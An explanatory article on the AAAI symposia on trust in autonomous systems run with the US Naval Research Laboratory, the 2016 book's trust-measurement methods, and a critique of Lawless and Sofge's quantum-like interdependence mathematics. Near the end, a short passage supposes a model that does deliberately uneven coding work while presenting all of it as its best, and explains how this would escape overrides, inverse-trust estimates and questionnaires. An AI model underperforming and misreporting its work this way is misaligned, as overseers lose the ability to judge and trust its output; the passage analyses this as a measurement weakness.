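# The AAAI symposia and books on trust and interdependence in autonomous systems organized with the US Naval Research Laboratory

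## What were the symposia, who ran them, and which books came out of them?

The AAAI symposia on trust and autonomy are a series of small research meetings, begun in 2013, about people who work alongside machines that make some of their own decisions. Donald Sofge and Ranjeev Mittu of the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) in Washington and William F. Lawless, a psychologist at Paine College in Augusta, Georgia, organized most of the meetings and edited a series of books that grew out of them. The best known is *Robust Intelligence and Trust in Autonomous Systems* (2016), edited by Mittu, Sofge and colleagues, which has twelve chapters by contributors from universities, defense laboratories and companies. Most of the contributors wanted to build machines that people can trust, or to measure that trust. Lawless and his co-authors also used the meetings and books to set out a theory of interdependence,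 the mutual influence among the members of a group.

Each spring and fall, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, holds several symposia together at one site for two and a half days. In its call for the fall 2017 series, AAAI set a target of about 40 participants per symposium, within a range of 25 to 75. Researchers propose a topic in two to five pages and become the chairs if AAAI accepts it. They choose the participants, collect the papers and draw up the schedule, while AAAI handles registration, local arrangements and publicity. Topics that already have a yearly conference do not qualify, because AAAI intends the series for new communities.

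AAAI also encourages speculative work and work in progress, which limits the strength of a symposium paper as evidence. Organizers present their own work too. In the computer science bibliography dblp, *AAAI Spring Symposia 2016* (2016) lists seven papers after the introduction for that year's meeting. Lawless co-wrote two of them, and Ira Moskowitz of NRL co-wrote three, including one with Lawless.

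### The organizers

Sofge is a computer scientist and roboticist who leads the Distributed Autonomous Systems Section of the Navy Center for Applied Research in Artificial Intelligence, part of NRL. He develops nature-inspired methods for sensing and for controlling autonomous robots. Mittu, an electrical engineer by training, works outside the Center as head of the Information and Decision Sciences Branch in NRL's Information Technology Division. His group studies decision support, visual analytics and human performance. These posts come from the publisher's biographies for *Bi-directionality in Human-AI Collaborative Systems* (2025), by Lawless, Mittu and colleagues. Each biography ends with a disclaimer that the views in the book are not necessarily those of the Navy or the Department of Defense.

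The two men's units have changed more in name than in substance. In 2014, Mittu's branch was called "Information Management & Decision Architectures". In the *Introduction* to their book on the Internet of Everything, Lawless, Mittu and colleagues gave the units' internal numbers as Code 5514 for Sofge's section, which was still called a "group", and Code 5580 for Mittu's branch.

Lawless had earlier worked on the US Department of Energy's nuclear waste. His fields at Paine College are mathematics and psychology. The call for the 2024 symposium listed him under NRL, but *An Entropy Approach to Interdependent Human–Machine Teams* (2025), by Lawless and Moskowitz, again gives Paine College as his address.

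### The symposia and their books

The 2013 symposium was entirely about trust, which was also half the subject in 2014. After that the organizers changed the theme every year or two. In 2015 they covered cyber threats to autonomous systems. *Reports on the 2015 AAAI Spring Symposium Series* (Agarwal, Andrist and colleagues) describes this symposium and six others. In 2016 the organizers asked whether AI could reduce human error. *Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence* (Lawless, Mittu and colleagues, 2017) combines and extends the themes of the 2015 and 2016 meetings.

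The next theme was context. In AAAI's 2017 program, the organizers asked whether a machine can compute the circumstances a person uses to interpret a situation. They gave a chaplain administering last rites as an example of a clear context and the fog of war as an uncertain one. In AAAI's call for 2018, they asked for papers on what may happen when connected devices begin "to reason, communicate and act on their own". The 2019 theme was partly a response to accidents involving self-driving cars, which had by then killed three people, including a pedestrian. In that year's AAAI call, the organizers asked whether people and machines could construct a shared context.

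In 2020 and 2021 the group turned to systems engineering, the discipline of designing a complex system as a whole. On the website for *AI Welcomes Systems Engineering*, the organizers called for a science of interdependence to support autonomous teams of humans and machines. In 2022 they returned to trust, this time including machines' trust in humans. For *Putting AI in the Critical Loop* they sought work on machines that may need to trust human guidance, and on "continual assurance", which means checking a system's safety during operation as well as design. The 2024 meeting again covered trust in both directions and added large language models.

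| Year | Symposium | Organizers | Resulting book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Trust and Autonomous Systems | Sofge, Kruijff, Lawless | AAAI technical report |
| 2014 | The Intersection of Robust Intelligence and Trust in Autonomous Systems | Burke, Wagner, Sofge, Lawless | *Robust Intelligence and Trust in Autonomous Systems*, Springer, 2016 |
| 2015 | Foundations of Autonomy and Its (Cyber) Threats | Mittu, Taylor, Sofge, Lawless | *Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence*, Springer, 2017 |
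| 2016 | AI and the Mitigation of Human Error | Mittu, Taylor, Sofge, Lawless | the same 2017 volume |
| 2017 | Computational Context | Mittu, Lawless, Sofge, Aha | a volume on computational context, Taylor & Francis |
| 2018 | Artificial Intelligence for the Internet of Everything | Mittu, Sofge, Moskowitz, Russell, Lawless | a volume of the same name, Elsevier, 2019 |
| 2019 | AI, Autonomous Machines and Human Awareness | Lawless (chair), Mittu, Sofge | a book, planned in the call |
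| 2020 | AI Welcomes Systems Engineering (spring and fall) | Lawless, Mittu, Sofge, Shortell, McDermott (spring) | a volume on systems engineering and AI, Springer, 2021 |
| 2021 | Leveraging Systems Engineering to Realize Synergistic AI/Machine Learning Capabilities | Lawless, Mittu, Sofge, Shortell, McDermott, Llinas, Marble | a second systems engineering volume, Springer, 2021 |
| 2022 | Putting AI in the Critical Loop | none named in the call | a volume from Elsevier, 2024 |
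| 2024 | Bi-directionality in Human-AI Collaborative Systems | Lawless, Mittu, Sofge and Fouad, with six others from Delft, Milan and Amazon | a volume of the same name, Elsevier, 2025 |
| 2025 | Current and Future Varieties of Human-AI Collaboration | Aha, Brambilla, Johnson, Langley, Lawless | – |

Sofge and Lawless sat on every committee from 2013 to 2021, and Mittu joined them from 2015. The other organizers varied with the theme. Gavin Taylor of the US Naval Academy helped with the meetings on cyber threats and human error, David Aha, from the same Navy Center as Sofge, with the one on computational context, and Stephen Russell of the Army Research Laboratory with the one on the Internet of Everything. SERC's *Call for Papers* (2019) lists Thomas Shortell of Lockheed Martin and Tom McDermott of the Stevens Institute of Technology on the committee for the first systems engineering meeting.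 AAAI's program for the 2021 meeting adds James Llinas of the University at Buffalo and Julie Marble of Johns Hopkins as organizers. By 2025 the meeting had moved from Stanford to a hotel by San Francisco airport, and the committee that AAAI announced included Lawless but not Mittu or Sofge.

Springer published four of the books, one each in 2016 and 2017 and two in 2021. The library catalogue links *Systems engineering and artificial intelligence* (2021), by Lawless, Mittu and colleagues, to both a spring and a fall symposium. The sixteen chapters of *Engineering Artificially Intelligent Systems* derive in part from the 2021 meeting, which took place online, according to the record for the book's opening chapter, *Motivations for and Initiatives on AI Engineering* (2021). Elsevier published *Artificial intelligence for the Internet of Everything* (2019), by Lawless, Mittu and colleagues,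 then the 2024 and 2025 volumes, and announced another for 2026. Lawless, Mittu and colleagues also introduced a special topic on context in *AI Magazine*, AAAI's periodical.

The early meetings got smaller, at least by number of papers, as the number of books grew. AAAI's 2013 collection, *Trust and Autonomous Systems*, has seventeen papers. The 2014 collection, *The Intersection of Robust Intelligence and Trust in Autonomous Systems*, has fourteen, and the 2016 collection has eight, including its introduction.

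In 2023 the group also began presenting its research on interdependent human-machine teams at AHFE, a yearly conference on human factors, the study of how people use tools and systems, according to the organizers' website for AAAI's *Bi-directionality in Human-AI Collaborative Systems*. Corti (2023), in *Call for Paper*, invited submissions to the 2024 symposium and mentioned plans for a follow-up conference with AHFE and a second book from Taylor and Francis. Two AHFE sessions on the risks and benefits of generative AI in human-machine teams followed in July 2025 and also led to a book, according to *Orchestrating Synthesized Human and AI-Agentic Workflows*, a paper for AHFE in 2026. The paper shares its title with a workshop on teams that include AI agents at AAAI's main annual conference, AAAI's *Orchestrating Synthesized Human and AI-Agentic Workflows*. AAAI held that conference's workshops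 in Singapore on 26 and 27 January 2026.

### The 2014 meeting

The 2016 book came out of a symposium held at Stanford from 24 to 26 March 2014. Sofge and Lawless organized it with Jennifer Burke of Boeing and Alan Wagner of the Georgia Tech Research Institute. The eight keynote speakers included Mittu, Dave Ferguson of Google's self-driving car project, and Julie Marble, who ran the program on hybrid human-computer systems at the Office of Naval Research. The other five were academics: Suzanne Barber of the University of Texas, Hadas Kress-Gazit of Cornell, Satyandra Gupta of Maryland, Mo Jamshidi of the University of Texas at San Antonio and Dirk Helbing of ETH Zurich.

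The organizers put thirteen questions to the participants. Seven were carried over from the 2013 meeting with little change. They concerned what trust connotes in different settings, how trust between two people differs from trust between a person and a machine, how to measure trust, how it affects the social life of a team, which validation procedures could create it, and how a machine might come to trust its operator. Four new questions were about robust intelligence, including what it would mean for a single agent, a team or a firm. The remaining two were about the validity of existing network models. The organizers also suggested a more unusual topic, whether thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, could supply a model of intelligent behavior. Lawless and Sofge returned to this idea two years later in a paper on "a thermodynamics of teams".

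The editors wrote in the preface that the book and this symposium "took on separate lives" afterward, so the book is not a record of the meeting. Burke helped to organize the symposium but did not edit the book, and its first editor, Mittu, had not been an organizer. Only four of the eleven chapters after the introduction, including the one in which Lawless and Sofge present their theory, have the same or nearly the same title as a 2014 paper. Lawless and colleagues described the separation in almost the same words in their 2017 preface, and explained that they had sought chapters from the participants "as well as more widely". A claim in one of the books may therefore never have been discussed at a symposium.

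### The terms

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its actions in situations its designers did not fully specify, while an automated system follows fixed rules. Gari Palmer, Anne Selwyn and Dan Zwillinger, three Raytheon engineers who contributed to the 2016 book, treat the two as ends of a range. They consider automated systems easier to trust because testers can check them against a specification, whereas an autonomous system may adapt to its situation. The editors use "hybrid team" to mean any combination of humans, machines and robots working together.

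Robust intelligence is the ability of an agent or a team to keep performing well when conditions change unexpectedly. Mittu and colleagues admit that it "has not been easy to define" and, rather than choose one definition, point to research programs of the National Science Foundation, the Army and the Air Force, and to IBM's programs that beat the world chess champion in 1997 and won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The chess program is a poor example of robustness, since the rules of chess do not change during a game. The editors' description of systems that learn, adapt and apply their experience to new problems fits the idea better.

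Trust is a person's willingness to rely on another agent when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. In the preface to the 2013 papers, published by AAAI, Sofge, Lawless and their cochair Geert-Jan Kruijff gave three examples of how trust differs from one machine to another. For an aircraft's flight control system, trust may mean that the aircraft meets strict structural criteria and that its controller is provably stable. For a humanoid robot, it depends more on whether the robot and the human correctly interpret each other's voice commands and gestures. A passenger in a self-driving car expects it to handle ordinary traffic, as well as a child running into the street or an engine fire. Engineers can test the flight controller against a written standard, but they can't list in advance everything that might happen to the car.

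The 2016 book's editors connected trust with robust intelligence through an example of two autonomous cars. Both drive themselves to different places, but the second can also warn its passenger of places where it should not drive. The editors thought people would probably see the second car as more robust. They left open whether people would also see it as more trustworthy, although they expected that people would generally trust a robust system more.

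The goal is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is, so that people neither over-rely on it nor ignore it. Taylor, Mittu, Ciara Sibley and Joseph Coyne describe both problems in the second chapter of the book. People who rely too much on a system grow complacent, and then miss things they should have caught or follow the machine into a mistake. If a system interrupts them with frequent false alarms, they lose trust in it and start to ignore even its correct alerts. On this account, the warning in the editors' example helps only if it is accurate, because a passenger who gets frequent false warnings will soon ignore them. A passenger who learns from accurate warnings where the car is unreliable will trust it less on those roads and, with good reason, more on others.

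## How did the 2016 book propose to build and measure trust in machines?

The 2016 book proposed two main ways of building trust. A robot can adjust its own behavior until its operator seems satisfied, or engineers can design a system so that its users can find out what it is doing and why. Some contributors measured trust by asking people about it, and others by observing whether people relied on the machine. These measurements did not always agree, which makes it harder for designers to tell whether an attempt to build trust has worked.

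### A robot that estimates its operator's trust

One operator may want a robot to cross a city quickly, while another may want it to avoid every obstacle, and either could change their mind if the robot were carrying hazardous material. In *Case-Based Behavior Adaptation Using an Inverse Trust Metric*, Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha (2014) considered it impractical to fix one trustworthy way of behaving in advance. They designed a robot that estimates how much its operator trusts it and changes its behavior when the estimate falls too low. They called the estimate "inverse" because the usual computational measures are of an agent's trust in others.

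The robot does not ask the operator, who may be too busy to answer, or may not be reachable for days during a search and rescue mission. It uses its own performance instead, which earlier research had found to be the strongest indicator of people's trust in robots. Each command that the robot completes counts as +1, and each command that it fails, or that the operator interrupts, counts as −1. The estimate is a weighted sum over the n commands since the robot last changed its behavior:

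Trust = w₁·cmd₁ + w₂·cmd₂ + … + wₙ·cmdₙ

Here cmdᵢ is the +1 or −1 for a command and wᵢ is its importance, so injuring someone counts more than being slow. In the experiments, the robot kept a behavior if the sum reached 5 and abandoned it if the sum fell to −5. If every weight were 1, the robot would need five more successes than failures to keep a behavior.

A "behavior" is a list of settings, such as the robot's speed and the distance it keeps from obstacles. When the robot abandons a behavior, it records the settings and how long they took to reach the lower threshold. It then compares its list of rejected behaviors with the lists from earlier searches. If an earlier operator rejected similar settings after similar lengths of time, the robot tries the behavior that finally satisfied that operator. This reuse of past solutions is called case-based reasoning. If no earlier case helps, the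 robot takes the rejected behavior that lasted longest and searches randomly for an untried one that differs from it as little as possible.

Floyd and colleagues tested the method with simulated operators. In the movement task, the robot drove between two places and could choose from 400 combinations of 20 speeds and 20 distances from obstacles. A speed-focused operator interrupted with 95% probability if the robot took longer than 15 seconds, but only 5% if it hit something. A safety-focused operator had the opposite preferences, and a balanced operator objected strongly to both faults. In *Learning Trustworthy Behaviors Using an Inverse Trust Metric*, Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha (2016) added a patrol task in which the robot also had to find explosives among six suspicious objects. Two more settings, for the time and distance of each scan, raised the number of combinations to 16,000.

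The table gives the average number of behaviors the robot tried before it found one it classed as trustworthy, with 500 trials per row.

| Task | Operator | Random search | Case-based reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | Speed-focused | 20.3 | 1.6 |
| Movement | Safety-focused | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Movement | Balanced | 27.0 | 1.8 |
| Movement | Drawn at random | 14.6 | 1.6 |
| Patrol | Speed-focused | 344.5 | 9.9 |
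| Patrol | Detection-focused | 199.9 | 5.5 |
| Patrol | Drawn at random | 269.0 | 9.3 |

The robot also revealed a problem that a designer might have missed. Operators who wanted speed accepted distances of 0.8 and 1.0 meters from obstacles but never 0.9. At 0.9 meters the robot took a direct but narrow path and had to slow down, whereas at 1.0 it took a slightly longer path that was much easier.

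These results show that memory makes the search much faster, but not that the estimate tracks trust, because both methods used the same estimate and the simulated operators interrupted according to rules about performance. A real operator might interrupt a good robot to deal with something more urgent. Floyd and colleagues assumed that this is rare and planned studies with real users. They also noted that their robot deals only with too little trust. An operator who trusts it too much will let it continue when it performs badly, and fewer interruptions raise the estimate.

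### The Trust V

Systems engineers often draw the development of a large system as a V. Going down the left side, they break the requirements into specifications for smaller and smaller parts. Going up the right side, they check the parts and then the whole system against those specifications, and finally test whether the system does its job in use. In the book edited by Mittu and colleagues, the Raytheon engineers Palmer, Selwyn and Zwillinger drew a second V alongside this one, for trust. They argued that trust, like quality, cannot be added to a finished system. If operators will ask a system why it did something, its designers must record the reasons for its requirements from the start.

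The Trust V is in practice a large table. Its rows are 18 "dimensions of trust", its columns are stages of development, and each cell lists methods for one dimension at one stage. Nine of the dimensions come from research on automation, including reliability, understandability and the rate of false alarms. Eight come from a Department of Defense definition of autonomy, such as the ability to learn or to work against an adversary. The last is safety when engineers combine several systems. For example, engineers can increase trust in a system's reliability by adding redundant parts or reusing components that people already trust, but they have to plan for either before building.

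Some of the methods aim to build trust by explaining a machine's actions. If a self-driving car suddenly changes lanes, its passengers will want to hear that there is an accident ahead, not that line 40 of some subroutine called for the change. The three engineers built a simpler kind of explanation, called Chatter, into a Navy system that detects swarms of attacking boats. Chatter monitors the system's data and alerts the operator when a value is unusually far from its average. The operator sets the threshold for an alert, the frequency of the messages and their level of detail. In a survey, users said that Chatter gave them more confidence in the system and that they wanted it. The engineers took this as validation, but they gave no figures, and greater confidence is an improvement only if the system deserves it.

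The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research organization that advises the US government, has objected to the whole vocabulary: "It is time to stop talking about 'building in trust'". In its view, the use of systems now in development is limited by people's ability to understand and describe how trustworthy those systems are. On this view, explanations are useful when they help people rely on a machine appropriately or give better grounds for believing claims about its safety. Chatter might well do one of these things, but a survey of people's confidence can't show whether it does.

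The Raytheon chapter also proposed ways to measure trust once a system is in use. The system can count how often its operator overrides it, the operator can rate its answers, or experts can review old records and judge whether it acted correctly. Palmer and his co-authors read a fall in overrides as a rise in trust. That is reasonable, but overrides would also fall if operators grew complacent. Only the expert review would distinguish trust from complacency, because the experts judge the machine as well as the person using it.

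### A questionnaire for trust in robots

Kristin Schaefer of the US Army Research Laboratory measured trust more directly, by asking people. Earlier researchers had mostly used a single question ("How much do you trust this robot?") or adapted a questionnaire about trust in other people or in automation. Her chapter in Mittu and colleagues' book describes how she built a questionnaire about trust in robots, the Trust Perception Scale-HRI (human-robot interaction).

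She first reviewed more than 700 articles and wrote 156 statements about robots, half positive and half negative. After 159 students responded to them, she looked for statements that clustered together statistically and dropped many that were redundant or drew lopsided answers, leaving 73. She shortened each statement to a word or phrase and replaced the seven-point scale with percentages, so the final score would run from 0 (no trust) to 100 (complete trust).

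Eleven experts on trust, robots or automation then judged whether each item belonged in the questionnaire. Schaefer combined their votes with a standard formula, the content validity ratio:

CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2)

N is the number of experts and nₑ is the number who rated an item extremely important. The ratio is 1 if all of them did, 0 if half did and −1 if none did. For "follow directions", which 10 of the 11 experts rated extremely important, the ratio was (10 − 5.5)/5.5, or about 0.82. The cutoff was 0.59, above which agreement among 11 experts is unlikely to be due to chance. An item therefore needed at least nine votes (0.64), since eight gave only 0.45. Fourteen items passed, including "reliable", "predictable" and "have errors", which counts against the robot. Schaefer also kept 24 items that the experts considered important and four, such as "friendly" and "lifelike", that some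 of them expected to matter as robots became more social, for a total of 42.

For the first test of the scale, 81 students watched a simulated military robot keep watch behind a building and announce the people it detected. They filled in the questionnaire after seeing only a picture of the robot, again after a video in which it reported every target, and a third time after a video in which its reports were 25% reliable. Schaefer predicted that scores would rise after the first video and fall after the second. The scores differed strongly across the three occasions (F(2, 79) = 119.10, p < 0.001). She removed two items that did not change, leaving the final 40. One of them was "operate in an integrated team environment", which all the experts had considered important.

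The test could not separate the effect of poor reliability from the effect of disappointment, because every student saw the reliable robot first. Six of the 40 items, including "friendly" and "keep classified information secure", changed after the first video but not significantly between the two videos, so they did little to detect the loss of reliability. The students also had nothing at stake and no occasion to rely on the robot. If trust is a willingness to rely on something when one could be harmed, they were reporting only an opinion of the robot. Schaefer's second test, in which a soldier and a robot navigated together, was closer to teamwork. The scale performed well there too, and had some benefits over an older questionnaire designed for automation.

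### Experiments with something at stake

Paul Robinette, Alan Wagner and Ayanna Howard, all then at Georgia Tech, tried to put people in risky situations without endangering them. Their chapter in the book edited by Mittu and colleagues covers 11 experiments with 770 participants recruited online. They started with short stories in which Bob decides whether to invest money with Alice or to hire her. In some versions, Bob could lose by trusting her. In others, the result was the same whatever either of them did, so no trust was involved by the researchers' definition.

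Wording affected the answers. In a first pilot with 20 people, some questions asked whether a decision showed that Bob did *not* trust Alice, which confused participants. Only 49% of answers about the riskless stories fitted the definition. In the next pilot, with 32 people and no negative questions, 79% did. Participants still fixed on words like "invest" and "hire", which suggest trust regardless of the numbers, so the researchers replaced them with "perform the action". In the full study of 128 people, 93% of answers about the risky stories fitted the definition, compared with only 66% across all the stories without trust. Some participants made up reasons for what they read, including one who decided that Bob was losing $2,000 out of friendship, though no story mentioned a friendship.

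The researchers then moved to a simulated maze that participants had to escape, with or without a robot guide. The wording of the trust question mattered very little here, but the incentive mattered a lot. At first, participants could earn a $1 bonus that shrank over time. Of those who chose the robot, 74% said they trusted it when its guidance affected their bonus, and 50% said so when it did not. The researchers then told a new group that they were in an emergency and would survive only if they got out in time. With this incentive, the figures were 74% and 33%, a much wider gap.

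Other participants went through two mazes with a robot that performed either well in both or badly in both. When the incentive was money, many people whose robot had guided them badly reported trusting it less but followed it again, because they thought it was better than having no guide. In the emergency version, reported trust matched people's choices more closely, with correlations of 0.66 in the first round and 0.75 in the second, but half of the people whose robot had failed still chose it again. Some pilot participants did not realize that their robot was failing. One followed a robot for almost 12 minutes while it searched everywhere except the corridor with the exit. When another robot kept driving into a wall, people took this as a signal that it had found the way out.

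The researchers concluded that a robot should recognize its own failures and tell people to look for help elsewhere. Wagner, Robinette and Howard later set out their account of trust and risk more fully in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (2019) and acknowledged that their experiments partly support and partly conflict with it.

Behzad Sadrfaridpour and colleagues studied trust in a factory setting, where a participant assembled Lego parts with a two-armed robot called Baxter. They modeled trust at each moment as a weighted sum of earlier trust, the performance of the robot and the human, and the robot's faults. Earlier trust had by far the largest weight (0.99 when the participant controlled the robot's speed). The model fitted fairly well in that condition (71%) but poorly when human and robot shared control (46%). They gave no sample size for the experiment.

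### Should researchers ask people or watch them?

The contributors disagreed about how much to rely on what people say. Floyd and his co-authors avoided questions because an operator might not have time to answer or might answer inaccurately, while Schaefer considered a good questionnaire the best available instrument. Mittu and colleagues wrote in their introduction that team members influence one another, which adds uncertainty to any measurement of them.

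Schaefer's results are good evidence that a questionnaire can detect a large change in a robot's reliability, but weaker evidence that the score predicts whether someone will rely on the robot, which is what a commander or factory manager needs to know. The maze experiments show why trust scores and reliance can differ. A person may follow a robot they distrust because they have no better option, so their behavior alone would overstate their trust.

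Holly Yanco of the University of Massachusetts Lowell and her co-authors used both surveys and experiments with robots to derive 14 guidelines and a model of what raises and lowers trust. Three of them had already worked with Poornima Kaniarasu on a behavioral measure, which counted how often operators warned a robot or took control of it. According to Floyd and colleagues, this count agreed closely with operators' survey answers about trust, although it could not detect increases in trust. Behavior can therefore match stated trust when people are free to take over from the robot, but researchers also need to ask people about their trust when they have no good alternative, as in the maze.

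### Measuring trust since 2016

In 2023 the US Department of Defense founded a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes work under that program at an Army laboratory in New Jersey, whose task is to develop standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust in weapons that use AI.

In *The Risks, Challenges, and Potential Opportunities With GenAI*, Schaefer, Tomaselli and colleagues (2026) argue that polished interfaces distort trust because people confuse being able to use a tool with understanding how it works. Much like the Raytheon engineers, they recommend that a system disclose its current status, plans, reasoning and predictions. They also suggest that generative models could translate technical output into plain language for decision makers. In the Trust V, the answers were to come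 from reasons that engineers had written down, but a language model can produce an explanation without any such record. Schaefer and colleagues list false output among the risks.

Most of the 2016 measures assume that poor performance is visible. That assumption would fail if, for example, a model did careful work on some coding tasks and poor work on others, but presented all of it as its best.

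An operator who did not notice the difference would have no reason to interrupt, so the inverse trust estimate would rise. Overrides would stay rare, and a user filling in Schaefer's questionnaire might honestly rate the model as reliable. All three measures would then show trust that the model had not earned. To find the difference, someone would have to grade the work itself and compare similar tasks. That is closer to the expert review of records that the Raytheon engineers suggested than to anything an operator could observe during normal use.

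## What do the editors mean by interdependence, and does their mathematics support it?

The editors use "interdependence" to mean that what each member of a group does depends on the others. In the closing chapter of the 2016 book edited by Mittu and colleagues, Lawless and Sofge argue that groups decide best when two opposed teams compete for the support of people committed to neither side. Their mathematics does not support this idea about institutions, though the idea is plausible and researchers could test it. Some of the formulas are true but apply equally to situations with nothing quantum about them. Others need conditions that Lawless and Sofge never show to hold for teams.

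### From interdependence to three teams

The book's introduction illustrates interdependence with the elk of Yellowstone National Park. When wolves are around, the mere threat of attack makes elk take a bite or two, look up and move on, so the plants they used to strip can grow back. Lawless and Sofge's own example is an assembly line, where one worker expects a part from another and does not know what to do if something else arrives.

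Psychologists often try to remove interdependence from their data because standard statistical tests assume that each participant's answers are independent. Lawless and Sofge begin their argument by objecting that this discards what makes a team useful. They also criticize game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, for treating interdependence as static and for valuing cooperation over competition. They point out that cooperation between rivals such as Apple and Google is collusion.

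The criticism of game theory is partly mistaken. Lawless and Sofge credit its "folk theorem" with the idea that a team's choice is the sum of its members' choices. The theorem is about repeated games, in which patient players can sustain many outcomes by punishing anyone who deviates, and economists use it to explain collusion. Game theory is also a mathematical model of interdependence, and a much older one than Lawless's own, which he called one of the few such models, if not the only one, in *The Symmetry of Interdependence in Human–AI Teams* (2025).

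Lawless and Sofge consider interdependence a resource for solving ill-defined problems, which have no agreed method of solution. They hold that every social situation supports two opposed interpretations and that a person can hold only one at a time, as with the drawing that looks like either a vase or two faces. They call this bistability. During the US government shutdown of 2013, for example, both parties deplored the shutdown and blamed each other for it. Committed people rarely consider opposing evidence fairly, so neither side judges its own case well. Neutral people can listen to both sides, join the one that convinces them and leave if the choice turns out badly.

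Robust intelligence therefore needs three teams, two opposed and one of neutrals. Nobody controls the result directly, because the competition governs what the teams do. Lawless and Sofge would measure it by counting who joins or leaves each side, rather than with questionnaires, but they concede that they still lack a reliable metric. The idea had already appeared in *Trust and Interdependence in Controlling Multi-Agent Multi-Tasking Autonomous Teams* (Lawless and Sofge, 2013), where two speakers debate before neutrals. *Quantum-Like Interdependence Theory Advances Autonomous Human–Machine Teams (A-HMTs)* (Lawless, 2020) added that majority rule makes neutrals the judges of a debate, whereas a consensus rule lets anyone block a decision.

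The weakest premise is that *every* situation has two sides. Engineers may be choosing among five designs, and a debate between two of them could leave out the best one. The proposal could still be good advice for disputes that do have two sides, provided that the neutrals are well informed and free to take either side.

### The correlation

To measure interdependence, Lawless and Sofge use a formula that statisticians call the intraclass correlation:

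ρ = (MS_G − MS_S) / (MS_G + (n − 1)·MS_S)

Here n is the number of people in each group, MS_G measures how much the groups differ, and MS_S measures how much people within the same group differ. If n is 4, MS_G is 10 and MS_S is 2, then ρ = (10 − 2)/(10 + 3 × 2) = 8/16, or 0.5, which means that people in the same group are fairly alike.

According to Lawless and Sofge, ρ runs from −1, for a collection of independent individuals, to +1, for slavish conformity. They are right about the upper end, since ρ is 1 when the members of each group are identical, but wrong about the lower end. If people are independent, the groups differ only as much as chance would produce, so MS_G is about equal to MS_S and ρ is about 0. The minimum is −1/(n − 1), which occurs when MS_G is 0. It is −1/3 for groups of four, and −1 only for pairs.

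A more serious problem is that ρ measures likeness, while teammates may depend on one another by being different. Suppose several crews of four must each pack exactly 40 boxes. If one member packs more, the others must pack less, so the members are completely interdependent. But all the crews have the same average, which makes MS_G zero and ρ −1/3. Lawless and Sofge's scale would place these crews toward the independent end.

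### The non-factorable state

The link to quantum mechanics depends on a joint description of two agents:

|ψ⟩ = (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2

The symbols 0 and 1 stand for two possible results of a measurement, such as two political views, and |00⟩ means that both agents give the result 0. Squaring 1/√2 gives the probability of each combination, so an observer would find both agents at 0 half the time and both at 1 the other half.

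Lawless and Sofge show that no separate descriptions of the agents, multiplied together, give this state. Such a product would be:

(a₁|0⟩ + b₁|1⟩)(a₂|0⟩ + b₂|1⟩) = a₁a₂|00⟩ + a₁b₂|01⟩ + b₁a₂|10⟩ + b₁b₂|11⟩

The state has no |01⟩ term, so a₁b₂ must be zero, and therefore either a₁ or b₂ is zero. If a₁ is zero, the |00⟩ term disappears, and if b₂ is zero, the |11⟩ term disappears. The state has both terms, so it cannot be factored. Lawless and Sofge infer from this that studying teammates separately loses information about the team.

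The proof is correct, but it also applies to playing cards. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether to seal two red cards or two black cards in two envelopes, one card in each. Each envelope has a 50% chance of holding a red card. Multiplying the separate probabilities would give a 25% chance of red in the first and black in the second, but that combination never occurs. No other pair of separate probabilities works either, for the same reason as above. Being non-factorable is therefore not enough to make a team quantum-like, since any two things that depend on each other are non-factorable.

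Experimenters can distinguish entangled particles from cards by choosing among several measurements on each particle. Bell's inequalities limit how strongly the measurements can agree if each particle's results are set in advance and neither particle influences the other, and entangled particles exceed that limit. In a comparable test of teammates, researchers would ask them different combinations of questions while preventing them from communicating, but Lawless and Sofge report no such test.

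Lawless, Moskowitz and Doctor (2023) partly answer this objection in *A Quantum-like Model of Interdependence for Embodied Human–Machine Teams*. They write that they want to borrow from quantum mechanics where they can, not to build a quantum model. An analogy does not have to pass a Bell test, but if the model is only an analogy, a proof about quantum states is not evidence about teams. To be justified, the analogy has to predict something that ordinary dependence does not.

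The state is also an odd way to represent opponents, because the two agents' views always match. For an undecided neutral person, Lawless and Sofge use a different formula, a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where a² and b² are the probabilities of finding the person on each side. These could equally be the ordinary probabilities that a voter will choose one party or the other.

Independent researchers have looked for cases where quantum models of judgment do better than ordinary ones. One candidate is the effect of question order in surveys, because a quantum measurement changes what it measures. Andrei Khrennikov, Irina Basieva, Ehtibar Dzhafarov and Jerome Busemeyer examined this in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (2014). People's answers often depend on question order, but people also tend to repeat an answer when asked the same question again, even with another in between. Standard quantum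 models can account for either fact but not both. Although the paper is subtitled "an unsolved problem", Lawless cites it in *Toward tunable advantages of quantum-like teams* (2026) for the similarity between psychology and quantum physics.

### The uncertainty relation

Lawless and Sofge next propose a limit on what a team can know about itself:

σ_A·σ_B ≥ 1/2

The formula comes from a theorem about a function and its Fourier transform, which gives the frequencies that make up the function. Their spreads, σ_A and σ_B, cannot both be small. For example, a click is short and contains a wide range of frequencies.

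In the 2016 chapter, Lawless and Sofge treat the spreads as a team's uncertainty about its skills and about its observations. They conclude that as a team gets more skilled, it observes its own performance less well and so benefits from a coach. For the theorem to apply, the team's observations would have to be the Fourier transform of its skills. Lawless and Sofge do not show this, and it is hard to see how they could, because the transform of a team's skill over time would show how quickly the skill fluctuates, not how well the team observes anything. People absorbed in a task may well overlook their own mistakes, but that would be a psychological finding that doesn't follow from this formula.

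Lawless and colleagues also liken 1/2 to a "gap" in reality and mention the half second or so before people become aware of a signal. But the limit is 1/2 only if frequency is in radians per second. In cycles per second, it is 1/(4π), or about 0.08. They acknowledge that the demonstration they cite of this tradeoff used signals that are easy to repeat, which is unlikely with teams.

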